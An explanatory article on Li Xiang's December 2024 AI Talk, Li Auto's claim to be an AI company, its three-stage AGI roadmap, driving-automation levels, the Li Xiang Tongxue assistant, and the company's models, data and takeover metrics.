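# Li Xiang's December 2024 AI Talk and the Li Xiang Tongxue assistant

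## The talk and Li Xiang's reasons for calling Li Auto an AI company

Li Xiang (李想) is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded the car website Autohome and later, in 2015, the carmaker Li Auto. He is Li Auto's chairman and chief executive. On 25 December 2024, he said in a streamed interview that Li Auto is an artificial intelligence company and that AI means "the entire future" for the company. Two days later, Li Auto released its in-car assistant, Li Xiang Tongxue (理想同学), as a phone app.

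Li Auto made its money from family cars. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists 500,508 deliveries, a third more than the year before, and vehicle sales of 138.5 billion yuan out of 144.5 billion yuan in revenue. Its five models cost between 200,000 and 600,000 yuan. Four are SUVs with a range extender, a petrol-driven generator that charges the battery on the road. Li explained in *理想汽车 2023 春季媒体沟通会* (2023), the transcript of a Li Auto press briefing, that he chose this design in 2016 because charging was difficult and batteries were expensive. Families could drive on electricity in town and still take a long holiday trip without queuing for a charger. The cars' success gave Li a reputation for practical judgement, which his staff later found hard to reconcile with his AI plans.

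### The event and its record

The 2024 Li Auto AI Talk ran online from 25 to 27 December. According to 俊翔 and 杨's *全场景端到端，理想智驾一路狂奔AI未来* (2024) in *Zhejiang Daily*, it combined the company's thinking on AI with news about assisted driving, a software update for the cars and the release of the app. The first episode was Li's conversation with Zhang Xiaojun, a technology writer at Tencent News. Li had given a speech on autonomous driving at an industry forum in Chongqing that June, which Huanqiu covered in *理想汽车CEO李想:自动驾驶新纪元已至* (2024). Wallstreetcn's *I don't want to be the CEO of an automotive company* (2024) therefore slightly overstates his absence when it presents the conversation as his return after nine months of public silence.

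Li Auto staged the programme and supplied at least one outlet with the video file, a text and subtitles. The Chinese version in circulation is an edited excerpt from the first episode. The Sina account 天天值得买 (2026) reposted it eighteen months later in *李想不想造车了？*. Zhang's questions are sharper than those in most company interviews, but she rarely follows up in the printed text, and a reader cannot tell whether she did on air. The excerpt is therefore good evidence of the case Li wanted to make, but much weaker evidence of how well he could defend it.

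Part of the best-known sentence is uncertain. In the excerpt, the words "in terms of the vision" appear in brackets before "means the entire future", apparently added by an editor. *理想为啥说自己是一家AI公司？* (天天值得买, 2026), a commentary that dates from December 2024 despite its later posting, quotes the sentence without them. The bracketed words make Li's statement about a long-term goal rather than the whole business. English versions are also confusing because the company's Chinese name (理想, "ideal") sounds exactly like the founder's, and translators have rendered the assistant as "Li Xiang" too.

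### Terms

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that a company can use to build many products. Li called it the operating system and programming language of the AI era. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though there is no agreed test for it. Li uses the term for a path of three stages. Embodied intelligence is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a car or a robot.

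Driving automation is divided into levels. At L2 the system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must watch the road the whole time, however much of the steering the car does. At L3 the system monitors the road within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. At L4 the car needs no driver within the set conditions.

Li did not keep to that distinction in the interview. He described L3 as "supervised" driving in which he would still have to keep watch and act as the last safeguard, which describes L2. He had been stricter at the March 2023 briefing, where he said everything carmakers were selling as L2-point-something was still L2. The looser usage matters when he gives dates, because a carmaker can reach "supervised L3" without ever letting the driver look away.

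### The argument

Zhang opened by teasing Li that he had built range extenders while others built purely electric cars. She asked whether he no longer wanted to build cars at all now that others were copying him. Li replied that Li Auto would certainly keep building them. He said electrification was the first half of the contest and intelligence the second, and by intelligence he meant AI, not conventional software. He said the car would develop from a means of transport into a "space robot" (空间机器人).

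In the interview he mostly asserted this without explaining why. He gave fuller reasons in the 2023 briefing, starting with his failed attempt to sell cars online at Autohome, where almost everything else he tried had worked. He said that 90 to 95 percent of that business happens offline, in storage, transport and handover, and that Autohome had changed none of it while adding a cost of 5,000 to 15,000 yuan per sale. He saw the same weakness in ride-hailing, where an app finds a car quickly but the trip itself costs as much as before.

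Li blamed software's limited effect on the physical world on what he called software 1.0, in which people write the rules and the machine follows them. He said this approach works well in the digital world. In software 2.0, the machine learns by imitating people. In driving, for example, a rule-based system can handle only situations its programmers foresaw, whereas a learning system can record what a human driver saw, decided and did, and train on the whole sequence. Li therefore argued that AI was the only kind of software that could change the physical world.

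This is a serious argument for using AI in cars, factories and shops, but a carmaker could accept all of it and remain a carmaker. Zhang made much the same point when she asked why he did not simply call Li Auto an electric-car company driven by AI.

He answered by returning to Autohome, but drew a different lesson from it. He called the website the greatest regret of his life, because in the age of the mobile internet he had picked a very narrow field and perhaps missed a forest for the sake of one tree. In his third venture he wanted to choose a forest and be the biggest thing in it. Unlike the online-sales story, which describes a way AI might benefit the company, this one gives only a reason to prefer a large market to a small one. A difficulty with that reason is that the larger market is also full of companies that do nothing but AI.

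This led him to the slogan that most reports repeated, that Li Auto is turning AI into cars rather than making cars intelligent, and that it wants to bring AI to every home. He added that the company's logo had never contained the word "auto". In this view, AI is the product and the car is one form it can take, and the assistant on a phone would be another.

### When the decision was made

Li first told his staff about the AI aim in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhang asked whether he was following a trend, and he said no. The company had settled on AI as a key direction in September 2022 and disclosed the strategy early the next year because it needed to attract talent.

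The written record supports him only in part, and he has not always given the same date. In a staff letter of 28 January 2023, which appears in full in *Li Xiang releases a company-wide message* (2023) on the car-news site 42HOW, he set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and traced the ambition to the company's founding. At the briefing two months later, he said the company had drawn up this plan in 2015. But in a staff letter from February 2021, which 42HOW also translated, the vision for 2030 was to become the world's number one smart electric vehicle enterprise. Li expected L4 driving to be standard by then, so AI was already important to him, but as a feature of the cars, and the targets he set were for market share.

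The 2021 letter therefore contradicts the claim that AI was the goal from the beginning. September 2022 is a more plausible date. *From Building Cars to 'Building Humans'*, from the automotive news service Gasgoo, dates the company's in-house chip project to 2022, and Li told the 2023 briefing that he had set up a team for AI in the cabin the year before. Both fit his account, although a maker of smart cars might have done the same without intending to become an AI company. According to 天天值得买's commentary, Li Auto began work on Mind GPT, the language model behind the assistant, in the first quarter of 2023. So even if Li had decided on AI the previous September, this work started after ChatGPT's release.

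### A bigger story, and a late start

Zhang also suggested that "AI company" was just a bigger story to tell. Li told her to look at the work, citing more than 10 billion yuan a year in research and development, with nearly half going to AI for driving, the assistant, retail and manufacturing. This is a better reply than the one about the forest. Still, he had just explained that he announced the aim in order to recruit, and the company did use it that way. *理想汽车2025销服储备管理校园招聘简章* (2024), a Li Auto recruitment brochure from that September, presented the vision of a world-leading AI company to graduates applying for jobs in sales, service and call centres. 天天值得买 noted that a grander story tends to bring carmakers more investment, customers and talent. These benefits don't make the claim false, but they are a reason to check it against the company's accounts.

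Whether Li Auto is an AI company depends on what one counts. By Li's figure, almost half of the research money went to AI. About 96 percent of revenue came from selling cars. In its annual report, Li Auto promised new battery-electric SUVs, more charging stations and a larger share of the market above 200,000 yuan for 2025. It also promised to keep embracing "intelligentization", which is more or less what it had denied doing in its slogan.

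Zhang asked why, if AI had mattered so much from the start, Li Auto was the last among its peers to work on assisted driving. The company began developing its own system only in 2021, when its two closest rivals, NIO and XPeng, already had theirs in customers' cars. Li answered that a founder has to do things in order. Li Auto had been the weakest of its peers at raising money, so it spent what it had on getting the product right and invested in technology platforms as it had more money, helped by stock listings in the United States in 2020 and Hong Kong in 2021.

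The sales figures make this believable. But he had given another reason at the 2023 briefing, where he said that the company began investing seriously in its own driving system only after Tesla had shown that the approach basically worked. Waiting for that proof was a sensible way to spend scarce money, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI was the company's purpose all along. It suggests that Li Auto's strength at the time was following quickly.

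### Staff, investors and the answer of June 2026

People complained almost at once that Li was neglecting his real business. Early in 2025 an otherwise admiring article on the Chinese site Laoyaoba acknowledged that many people thought so, and reported the company's reply that going "all in" on AI was the right choice. The company was then in a position to make that argument because it had just passed 500,000 annual deliveries, although it had started 2024 with a target of 800,000 and cut it twice.

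On 26 January 2026, Li called an online meeting of all staff at short notice and spoke for most of two hours about AI. Gasgoo's *Li Auto Uses Two Hours, Chasing AI's "Last Bus"* (2026) gives the fullest account. Li told employees that 2026 was the last chance for any company to become a leading AI player, and that at most three companies in the world would develop foundation models, chips, operating systems and embodied intelligence together. Li Auto aimed to be one of them. He also said it would build humanoid robots, which he had said in the December 2024 interview would have to wait until the company had solved L4 driving.

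Many employees wrote on the internal network that they did not understand what Li was saying. Some understood him but wanted to hear about something else. One told the newspaper *21jingji*, as EVMagz reported in English, that AI was not the most urgent matter and that a review of the company's top-priority tasks would have been more welcome. Vehicle sales were falling short of expectations, and Li Auto was preparing to close about 100 weak stores.

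Sun Shaojun, founder of the car-information firm Carfans, gave Gasgoo a milder explanation. He said Li had presented a vision without specific targets to employees who had always worked towards the next delivery figure, and most of the talk had no bearing on their immediate interests. Sun thought the staff of NIO or XPeng might have followed it more easily. He traced the deeper problem to disappointing sales of two electric models, the Mega and the i8, which hurt profits and drew Li back to the car business just when he had hoped to focus more on AI.

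Li Auto's results for the first quarter of 2026 gave the doubters more evidence. Deliveries rose 2.5 percent year on year, but revenue fell 11.4 percent to 23 billion yuan, and the company made a net loss of 2.3 billion yuan, compared with a profit of 647 million a year earlier. Several senior executives had left since mid-2025, and the autonomous-driving team lost the most people. Gasgoo's *Li Xiang* (2026) reports these figures and includes Li's answer to his critics.

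That June, Li wrote on social media that whenever he talked about AI or embodied intelligence, some people told him that carmakers should just focus on building cars. He believed that after the company's coming launch event they would think Li Auto was "doubling down on our core business". His argument depends on redefining the car as the first robot to enter the physical world. Under that definition, chips, models and operating systems are parts of the car, so spending on them is spending on the core business. Gasgoo found some support for this in Li Auto's cash reserve of 94.3 billion yuan and in the rest of the industry, where by one rough count at least 17 large carmakers had announced robotics projects. The reserve is large enough to fund the bet for some time. The robotics projects show that other carmakers are making similar bets, but they could all be wrong.

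At the launch in mid-June, Li Auto presented its own chip, a new model and a new driving system. Li defined an "embodied AI vehicle" as one that protects human safety, completes tasks independently and is more efficient than a human. He said Li Auto must achieve this over the next decade, so it is a goal rather than a claim about what the company is today. Gasgoo's *Li Xiang Talks AI, A Chasm Behind Him?* (2026) reports that Li Auto's shares closed 1.5 percent lower on 16 June and fell another 3.75 percent the next day. Gasgoo took the falls as a sign that the event had not persuaded investors. Two days of trading, with no comparison to the wider market, are weak evidence for that, and the first-quarter loss is a better reason for investors to hesitate.

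## Three stages to AGI, from driver's aid to family member

In the December 2024 interview, Zhang asked how AI products would change as the technology improved. Li described three stages on the way to AGI, which differ in how much a person hands over to the AI. In the first, the person makes the decisions and is responsible for the result. In the second, the person only gives orders, and in the third, the person no longer does even that. Li Auto's ten-year goal of June 2026, a car that completes tasks independently, corresponds to the second stage.

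### Who decides and who answers

Li called the first stage "enhancing my abilities" (增强我的能力). The AI helps, but the person makes the final decision because the AI is not yet good enough to work alone. In 天天值得买's Chinese text, Li says the responsible party at this stage is "me". An English summary on the brokerage site Moomoo also describes users of L3 driving as responsible for how the car drives.

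In the second stage, "becoming my assistant" (成为我的助手), a person gives the AI one or more tasks and it completes them on its own. In Li's example, he would tell an L4 car to fetch his child from school, and the car would drive there with nobody in it, recognise the child's face and open the door. He expects AI to reach mass use at this stage, which he compared to the iPhone 4. According to Li Auto's summary of the event, the assistant would by then be an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

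Li also said that the AI would take responsibility for the result (对结果承担责任), but he did not explain how. A car cannot pay damages, so if it let the wrong child in or hit a cyclist on the way home, the parent who sent it, Li Auto or an insurer would have to answer for it. Li may have meant only that the AI would be reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, which one could test by counting failures. But in the first stage he had tied responsibility to being the last safeguard in the car, and in the second stage nobody is in the car.

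He touched on the subject again at the June 2026 launch. Wang Linlin (2026) reports in *电动车+职业司机+AI计算机+生活助手，才是李想的具身智能汽车*, published by *Beijing News*, that he said conventional smart cars aim at "functional safety", which puts avoiding liability first. Engineers use that term for preventing malfunctions from causing harm, so his description was hostile. Li wanted cars to put protecting people first and to be safer than a human driver. A carmaker could show it means this by accepting liability whenever its system drives, but Wang reports no such offer.

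The third stage is the "silicon-based family member" (硅基家人), which manages the household without needing instructions. It knows Li, his children and his friends, perhaps better than he does. After his death, his memories would become part of it. He said he was most excited by the belief that he and his team could achieve this in their lifetime.

Li's scheme covers control in less detail at this stage than at the others. He did not discuss who could overrule the AI, what it would do when two family members wanted different things, or whether his friends would agree to a machine knowing them so well. He said only that his memories would continue, and did not claim that he himself would live on.

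Li used a different set of stages in his second AI Talk, in May 2025. *Long road to go until AI passes its driving test* (Li Fusheng, 2025), published in *China Daily*, reports that he now divided AI into tools for information, tools that assist, and tools for production, which do a person's work. Li said that most applications were still at the first stage and that his own working hours had not become shorter. The word "assistant", which in December 2024 had described an AI that finishes jobs alone, now described one that does not.

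### Two scales, each with an L3

Li Auto hoped to reach "L3 supervised intelligent driving" in 2025. The company explained this loose use of "L3" in its summary of the event, which describes L3 as a forerunner of L4 rather than an extension of L2, because older L2 systems relied on preset rules while Li Auto's new system learned from human driving.

This sorts cars by how their software works, while the standard levels sort them by who has to watch the road. Drivers need the standard levels to know whether they can look at a phone. Who has to watch also affects who is to blame. It is reasonable to hold drivers responsible for everything the car does if they must supervise it throughout, but much less so if the manufacturer has said they may look away.

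In his June 2024 speech in Chongqing, Li had insisted on the words "autonomous driving" and rejected both "intelligent" and "assisted" driving, according to 天天值得买. Insisting on that wording became harder in spring 2025. A Xiaomi car crashed fatally in late March, and in April China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told carmakers not to exaggerate in their marketing and to make drivers fully aware of what their systems could not do. When Li Auto updated its L-series cars on 8 May, *理想L系列智能焕新版发布* (Wen, 2025) described even the more capable of its two driving systems, AD Max, as "advanced assisted driving". Press coverage of the June 2026 launch also used "assisted". The timing suggests that the ministry's demand had an effect, although journalists may have changed their wording without prompting from Li Auto.

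Li mentioned another L3 in the interview when he said that everyone still had to get the tickets to "AGI L3" and to L4 in autonomous driving. AGI L3 has nothing to do with cars and probably refers to agents, the third of the five levels that OpenAI adopted in 2024 (chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations). Li Auto's roadmap fits this reading because it puts the agent and the L4 car in the second stage. ChinaEVHome's *From Serial Entrepreneur to Going All-In on Li Auto* (2025) also reproduces a Chinese chart of AGI from L1 to L5 and captions it "The AI agent", but does not mention OpenAI. Whatever the term's origin, AGI L3 belongs to Li's second stage, after L3 driving in the first.

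### The simplest robot

Li expects AI to move from cars into other bodies. When Zhang asked about humanoid robots, he put the probability that Li Auto would make them at 100 percent, but said it was not yet time. CnEVPost's *Li Auto Will Eventually Venture Into Humanoid Robots, Says CEO* (2024) reports his reasoning that a car is the simplest robot because it works without touching anything and travels on standardised roads, among people who have all learned the same rules. He asked how Li Auto could solve anything harder if it could not solve L4 driving.

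This leaves out how much harm a mistake can do. A factory robot that drops a part can usually try again, but a car that misjudges a junction may kill someone. CnEVPost noted in the same article that the robot maker UBTech already had humanoids working in Nio and Zeekr car factories. Some robots can therefore be useful before cars drive themselves, if their tasks are narrow and their mistakes do little harm.

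Li's argument also weakens his later claim that driving prepares the way for humanoids. Huanqiu quoted him in March 2026 as saying that Li Auto had shown that one model could both drive a car and control a robot. That June, Zhan Kun, who leads the company's work on foundation models, told reporters that a robot has three main tasks: interaction, movement and manipulation. According to Wallstreetcn, he thought that the language ability developed for cars would very probably transfer. Cars give Li Auto practice at interaction and movement but almost none at manipulation. They are simple because they avoid contact, while housework consists largely of handling things.

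The company began developing robots without waiting for L4. By May 2026 it was working on two, a wheeled one for factories and shops and a humanoid. Gasgoo reported a timetable in which humanoids would have the general abilities of a six-year-old between 2030 and 2035, of a twelve-year-old by 2040 and of an eighteen-year-old at around the time of AGI. This can still fit the order Li set out, since research needs a head start and he expects L4 cars from 2028. The ages are a loose measure, because six-year-olds can do many things with their hands that are difficult for robots. But they suggest a rough date of after 2040 for the third stage, since an AI that runs a household would presumably need an adult's abilities.

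Li ruled out robotaxis in the interview. He said that Li Auto's mission was to "create a mobile home, create a happy home", and that people want to own a car for the same reasons that they buy a house. He thought L4 would make family cars cheaper, so more people would want one, but he acknowledged that the next five or ten years would show whether he was right. Nio's chief executive had also rejected robotaxis, while XPeng planned to launch one in 2026 and let others run the service.

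He did not explain why L4 would make a car cheaper. The saving is easier to see for taxis, because a robotaxi has no driver to pay. Robotaxis are also the most direct answer to his old complaint about the cost of ride-hailing. A robotaxi could also take children to school, and its operator would be an obvious party to hold responsible. A company that depends on selling family cars has good commercial reasons to prefer ownership, but families may not share that preference.

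### From space robot to embodied intelligence

The "space" (空间) in Li's December 2024 phrase "space robot" means room or three-dimensional space, although a Chinese translation printed beside CnEVPost's article rendered it as outer space. At the i8 launch in July 2025, Li went further, saying that building cars was just the process and that Li Auto's future was as a robotics company.

By the following May, he was using "embodied intelligence" for any machine that has sensors, models and processors and can work autonomously. The definition includes self-driving cars, but a car that needs constant supervision does not quite meet it.

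Li gave a fuller version on 15 June 2026. He said an embodied-intelligence car combines four things: an electric car, a professional driver, an AI computer and a life assistant. The electric car and the computer are the body, and the driver and the assistant are the intelligence. Sun (2026), in *“是‘四位一体’的结合体！”李想再谈“具身智能汽车”*, reports that Li does not consider today's smartphones and smart cars really intelligent, because they are still built around functions. An ordinary smart car offers particular functions in particular situations and shares the driving with a person. Li wanted a car that learns human skills in general and finishes the job by itself.

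Gasgoo pointed out that "professional driver" means autonomous driving, "AI computer" means computing power and "life assistant" means the AI in the cabin, and that Tesla, XPeng and Nio talk about all three. It compared Li Auto to a restaurant that lists its chefs, farm suppliers and wine cellar and then calls itself a new species of dining.

The criticism is fair about the parts. But the definition requires the car to finish tasks alone, a standard that existing cars fail and that applies the second of Li's three stages to a car. At the launch, Li Auto demonstrated one small example in which a car, given a single spoken command, moved from an ordinary parking space to a charging space, charged itself and drove back.

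### An L4 car in three years

In December 2024 Li Auto said it hoped to launch its first car designed for L4 in three years, around the end of 2027, if the technology, the product, government policy and public trust in AI were all ready. It also said a carmaker would first need a fleet of more than 5 million cars, command of a VLA model (which combines vision, reasoning in language and action), and money for the best people and enough computing power.

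The fleet of 5 million cars was the only condition with a number, and Li Auto was not selling enough to reach it in three years. Sina's *李想:未来百分百会做人形机器人，但先要解决L4自动驾驶* (2026), a reprint of a December 2024 article, puts the company's total deliveries at 1,075,400 by the end of November 2024. Li Auto would have had to sell about 1.3 million cars a year to meet the target, but it sold half a million in 2024, its best year up to then.

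Sales then fell. Li Auto delivered about 406,000 cars in 2025, which took its total to 1,540,215. At that pace it would need another eight and a half years to reach 5 million. The total had risen to 1,907,926 by 30 November 2026 (Monika, 2026, *Li Auto delivers 45,250 vehicles in November, cumulative deliveries exceed 1.9 million*). November was a better month than most that year, but even at that rate Li Auto would not reach 5 million until 2032.

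| Pace from December 2026 | Cars a year | Total reaches 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average of January to November 2026 | about 401,000 | August 2034 |
| November 2026 | 543,000 | August 2032 |
| Pace needed to get there by the end of 2028 | about 1.48 million | December 2028 |

These figures overstate the company's position, because total deliveries include older cars whose data is no longer much use. At a shareholders' meeting in May 2026, an investor complained that drivers had noticed no real improvement in the software. Li replied that Li Auto could not develop its next model with data from the previous generation of cameras and had to wait for new cars to collect better data. If so, the fleet that can help the company reach L4 is much smaller than 1.9 million.

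Li has nevertheless stayed close to his original date. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that he told staff in January that Li Auto aimed to achieve L4 no later than 2028. In the May timetable, the L4 period runs from 2028 to 2033. An unsourced overview, Sina's *理想汽车未来在自动驾驶技术（L4）方面的具体规划是什么* (2026), quotes him as saying "2028 or 2029" in conversation with the entrepreneur Luo Yonghao.

The most likely explanation is that the company no longer treats 5 million as a strict requirement. In *对话理想汽车谢炎、詹锟* (2026), an interview published by the technology outlet 光子星球, Li Auto's chief technology officer, Xie Yan, said that a large enough fleet was still a precondition, but that the quality of the driving it recorded also mattered and that extra data brings smaller gains as a model improves. Li Auto also hopes to make up for its smaller fleet with simulated driving. Zhan gave another reason to look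 beyond quantity. He said L3 and L4 depend increasingly on how the model handles situations it has never encountered. For example, a car can probably survive bumping into an ostrich, but bumping into an elephant may overturn it, and the system has to infer this without having encountered either on the road.

These are good reasons to doubt that the number of cars is decisive. They also mean that the January promise depends on a research result that nobody can schedule, rather than on sales. Because L4 applies only within set conditions, Li Auto could keep the promise in a limited way. A car that parks and charges itself in approved car parks, with nobody responsible for watching it, might qualify as L4 long before any car could cross a busy city to collect a child from school.

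### What Li said about risk

Zhang asked Li how AI would change humanity, and Li said it would definitely be for the better. In Alibaba's English version, he explains that the internet gave people equal access to information and that AI is starting to do the same for knowledge and ability. The published interview does not discuss misuse, privacy or loss of control, though Li's examples raise all three. They include a car that identifies children by their faces and a household manager that acts without instructions.

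Li Auto's safety claims at the AI Talk were about crashes, and its aim was to eliminate all accidents causing serious injury or death. The company had removed the radar sensors at the corners of its cars and relied mainly on cameras, but it kept lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and called it a "seat belt". By March 2026 Li was describing lidar as a precise ruler that helps the cameras judge distance. Three months later, although cameras were doing more of the sensing, the company's technical leaders still wanted lidar as a safety backstop for L3 and L4.

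The company also said that its safety systems had prevented more than 4.15 million potential accidents, over 1,000 of them severe. Automatic braking and steering do prevent some crashes, but counting them requires judging what would have happened without the systems, and the company did not say how it made that judgment. It also did not say how often the systems had braked for no reason. Crashes per kilometre, compared with similar cars driven without the systems, would be much better evidence.

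The statement closest to what AI researchers call alignment, making a system act as people intend, came in the same week as the May 2025 talk. In a report on the L-series launch, Wen wrote that Li Auto used a "superalignment" (超级对齐) mechanism to make its driving model follow traffic law, ethics and people's habits, so that it would break fewer rules and disturb other drivers less. OpenAI had popularized the term in 2023 as a name for the problem of controlling AI much more capable than humans. Li Auto applied it to the smaller but real problem of making a car drive lawfully and considerately.

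It is also harder than it sounds, because law, ethics and habit often conflict. Many drivers exceed the speed limit or push into gaps. A car that copies them breaks the rules, but one that doesn't may annoy its owner. Owners of the L9 Livis, the SUV that Li Auto launched in May 2026, found it sluggish and too timid around other traffic, and Xie promised that the next version would be more assertive. Li Auto has to decide how assertive the car can safely be, and the consequences fall on other people as well as the owner.

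By June 2026 the company was also dealing with hallucination, a risk specific to language models. Sun explains that in a car, a model might suggest a restaurant that has closed or a route along a road under construction, and that a hallucination could even endanger the people inside. Li Auto therefore has one part of the system interpret what the user wants and another check whether it is possible in the real world before planning the route. This should catch many errors if the second part has up-to-date information.

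Li Auto planned a December 2026 update to make the Livis safer and more efficient than a human driver, with reactions 56 percent faster. Quick reactions help in an emergency, but a good driver avoids many emergencies by noticing problems early, which reaction time does not measure.

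## Foundation models, scaling and the money behind them

Li wanted the assistant and the self-driving car to run on models that Li Auto trained itself. In 天天值得买's text of the December 2024 interview, he calls the foundation model a watershed and asks which of China's hundreds of electric-car companies will ever be able to build one.

Li said there are so many of these companies because China's supply chain is so complete. A new carmaker can buy most of what it needs, but few companies can make large software such as an operating system or a large cloud service. Li put the foundation model in the same class, calling it the "operating system plus programming language" (操作系统加编程语言) of the AI era. He did not explain the comparison, but presumably he meant that applications run on a foundation model as they run on an operating system, and that people can tell it what to do in ordinary words instead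 of code. He expected the resulting product to sit above every device and service.

The comparison with operating systems supports only half of his case. Few companies make operating systems, but many have sold good computers and phones that run someone else's. Li Auto nearly conceded this on its 2024 results call, transcribed in Statementdog's *理想汽車 (LI) 2024 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. A company representative told analysts that Apple, Microsoft and Android had all succeeded with different positions, and that Li Auto would be a device maker with its own models and operating system, much like Apple. So a carmaker can do without its own model, and Li Auto later added DeepSeek's models to its app.

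Xie Yan, the chief technology officer, gave 光子星球 a better reason in June 2026. He said some problems are easiest to solve by designing the chip and the model together, which a company can't do if it buys either one.

### Two systems that were meant to become one

In December 2024, Li Auto had a language model for the assistant and a separate pair of models for driving. Li Xiang expected them to merge into a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

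| Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mind GPT | Speech, text and pictures | Answers, and commands to the car |
| End-to-end network | Sensor data from the road | A path for the car to follow |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | Images of the road | A description of the scene and a decision, in words |
| Planned VLA | Three-dimensional vision, language and navigation | Reasoning and driving actions |

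"End-to-end" means that one network turns sensor data into a path, without separate hand-written programs for recognising objects, predicting their movements and planning a route around them. Li Auto's January 2025 release describes a display that lets drivers watch this process. One window shows ten possible paths, from which the system picks the one most like an experienced driver's. Another shows a heat map of the network's attention, and a third shows the VLM's reasoning as a dialogue. The VLM also handled smaller tasks, such as recognising snow and suggesting the slippery-road mode.

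Li argued for merging the models because each had a weakness. He said the end-to-end network relied on "compressed memories". A network trained to imitate drivers stores the patterns of millions of recorded scenes in its weights. It handles similar scenes well, but may have nothing useful to draw on when a scene is unlike any of them. Li thought a car could reach L4 only if it also had strong reasoning, which language models have.

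In his view, a language model has the opposite problem because it represents the world through words and flat pictures, and pictures cannot reproduce physical space. It would need three-dimensional representations, which he expected to come from diffusion, a technique that generates data by starting with noise and removing it step by step.

The argument that every foundation model must become a VLA is more convincing for driving than for assistants. An assistant that helps with homework needs spatial understanding only if it is also going to move something, so the argument depends on every assistant eventually having a body.

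Li was franker about the existing system on the results call. He compared the end-to-end network and VLM to a monkey learning to drive with a human beside it, and said "neither of them are strong enough". He also said on the call that the system had come first in several press comparisons, which is consistent with his criticism if the competing systems were weak too.

### How far the merger had gone by June 2026

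Li Auto presented its next generation of models, named Mach (马赫), on 15 June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026) describes two language-capable models. Mind-Pro runs the assistant's agent functions. Mind-Edge runs entirely in the car, continuously tracks what is happening around it and can operate the car's hardware without uploading data. A third model, Mach VLA, handles driving.

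The two driving models had merged into one, Mach VLA. *理想汽车再进化* (刘俊宏, 2026) describes it as a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks, only some of which run for any given input. A new visual encoder, 3D ViT, gives it a three-dimensional picture of the road.

The larger merger, between the assistant and the driving model, had not happened. Zhan Kun, the head of foundation models, told 国仁 and 颐圣 (2026) in *32问理想AI转型* that this was because he thought driving was best built on vision and conversation on language. Each still needs some of the other, since the assistant has to see what passengers are doing, and language has been an important intermediate signal in training the driving model. He described a foundation model native to both as a possible long-term trend. Eighteen months earlier, Li had said that much the same thing was certain to happen, but he gave no date.

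Xie still defended language in the driving model. He said that if a police officer is gesturing in the road, the car has to work out what the officer wants, and no amount of recorded or generated data will solve that. XPeng has taken the opposite approach. According to 快科技's *理想、小鹏辅助驾驶升级 直接对标特斯拉FSD V14* (2026), XPeng's second-generation model turns images directly into driving commands, which cuts its response time to under 80 milliseconds.

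The main drawback of reasoning in words is that it is slow. Li Auto gives Mach VLA's response time as 0.28 seconds, 40 percent less than before, which would put the old system at about 0.47 seconds. The company says this shortens braking distance by about 6 metres at 120 km/h. That figure is consistent with a comparison to the human reaction time it uses, 0.45 seconds, because a car at that speed travels 5.7 metres in the 0.17-second difference. But 0.28 seconds is very little time to write a sentence, so language is likely to help more in training, or in a slower process that runs alongside the driving, than in an emergency.

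### Clips, kilometres and takeovers

Li Auto said in December 2024 that it had confirmed a "scaling law" for driving, meaning that performance improves predictably with more data and computing power. The company's summary of the AI Talk gives these figures:

- 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for Mind GPT, which the company had updated more than 30 times in a year
- 8.1 EFLOPS of computing power for training, or 8.1 billion billion operations a second
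- 2.9 billion kilometres driven with its driving system by 25 December

These figures measure inputs and do not show how good the models were. Li Auto measured results by MPI, the average distance between human takeovers. It wanted to reach 100 kilometres in 2024, then 500 and perhaps more than 1,000 over the following two years. It estimated that reaching an MPI of 500 kilometres would require 20 million video clips, and that collecting them would take 5 billion to more than 10 billion kilometres of driving.

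At the lower figure of 5 billion kilometres, the company would keep one clip for every 250 kilometres driven, and in December 2024 it had 58 percent of the distance. At the higher figure of 10 billion, it would keep one every 500 kilometres, and had 29 percent. According to the January 2025 release, the latest version had learned from 8 million clips. Spread over 2.9 billion kilometres, that is about one clip every 360 kilometres. At that rate, 20 million clips would take about 7.3 billion kilometres, so the estimate was consistent with the company's experience. The match is rough, since cars can also record useful clips while a person is driving, and those kilometres may not be in the total.

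Zhan's interview with 国仁 and 颐圣 helps explain why the company discards so much data. A few hundred cars can record all the ordinary driving a model needs, but rare situations turn up only in a very large fleet. Software in each car checks which scenes are difficult and sends back only those worth having. Li Auto then removes bad driving, which it can identify afterwards by checking, for example, how much room a driver left for the car behind when changing lanes.

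The same release put the 8-million-clip version at "the hundred-kilometre level", so Li Auto roughly met its 2024 goal. It also reported that combined MPI had risen 47.8 percent since testing began in November, which implies it started at around 68 kilometres.

The next goal was much steeper. Li Auto expected a 2.5-fold increase in data, from 8 million clips to 20 million, to raise MPI fivefold. If one power law connected the two points, MPI would grow as the number of clips raised to the power 1.76, and 1 million clips would give less than 3 kilometres between takeovers. Li Auto had 1 million clips in the summer of 2024, when it was already letting customers test the system. The figure seems too low, so either the relationship is more complicated or the company expected something besides data to help.

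A published scaling law would show how much the training clips improved Li Auto's driving system. To establish one, researchers train a series of models that differ only in size or data, test them all in the same way, fit a curve and check whether it predicts the next model's performance. Li Auto instead announced a target and a rising trend. It changed the software as well as the data between versions, including a switch to end-to-end driving on motorways, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of the clips.

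MPI also depends on where people drive. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 50 kilometres in town and every 300 on the motorway. If it drives equal distances on each, its combined MPI is 86 kilometres. If motorways make up 80 percent of the distance, as they might over a holiday, MPI rises to 150 with no change in the car. Nervous drivers would lower the figure because they take over sooner.

By June 2026 Li Auto's engineers expected diminishing returns from data, which Zhan called a "logarithmic curve". This can be compatible with the 2024 forecast, even though it sounds like a retreat from it. A car with an MPI of 100 kilometres drives roughly 99 percent of its kilometres without intervention, and one with an MPI of 500 drives 99.8 percent. That is a gain of less than one percentage point, but the driver would notice it every day.

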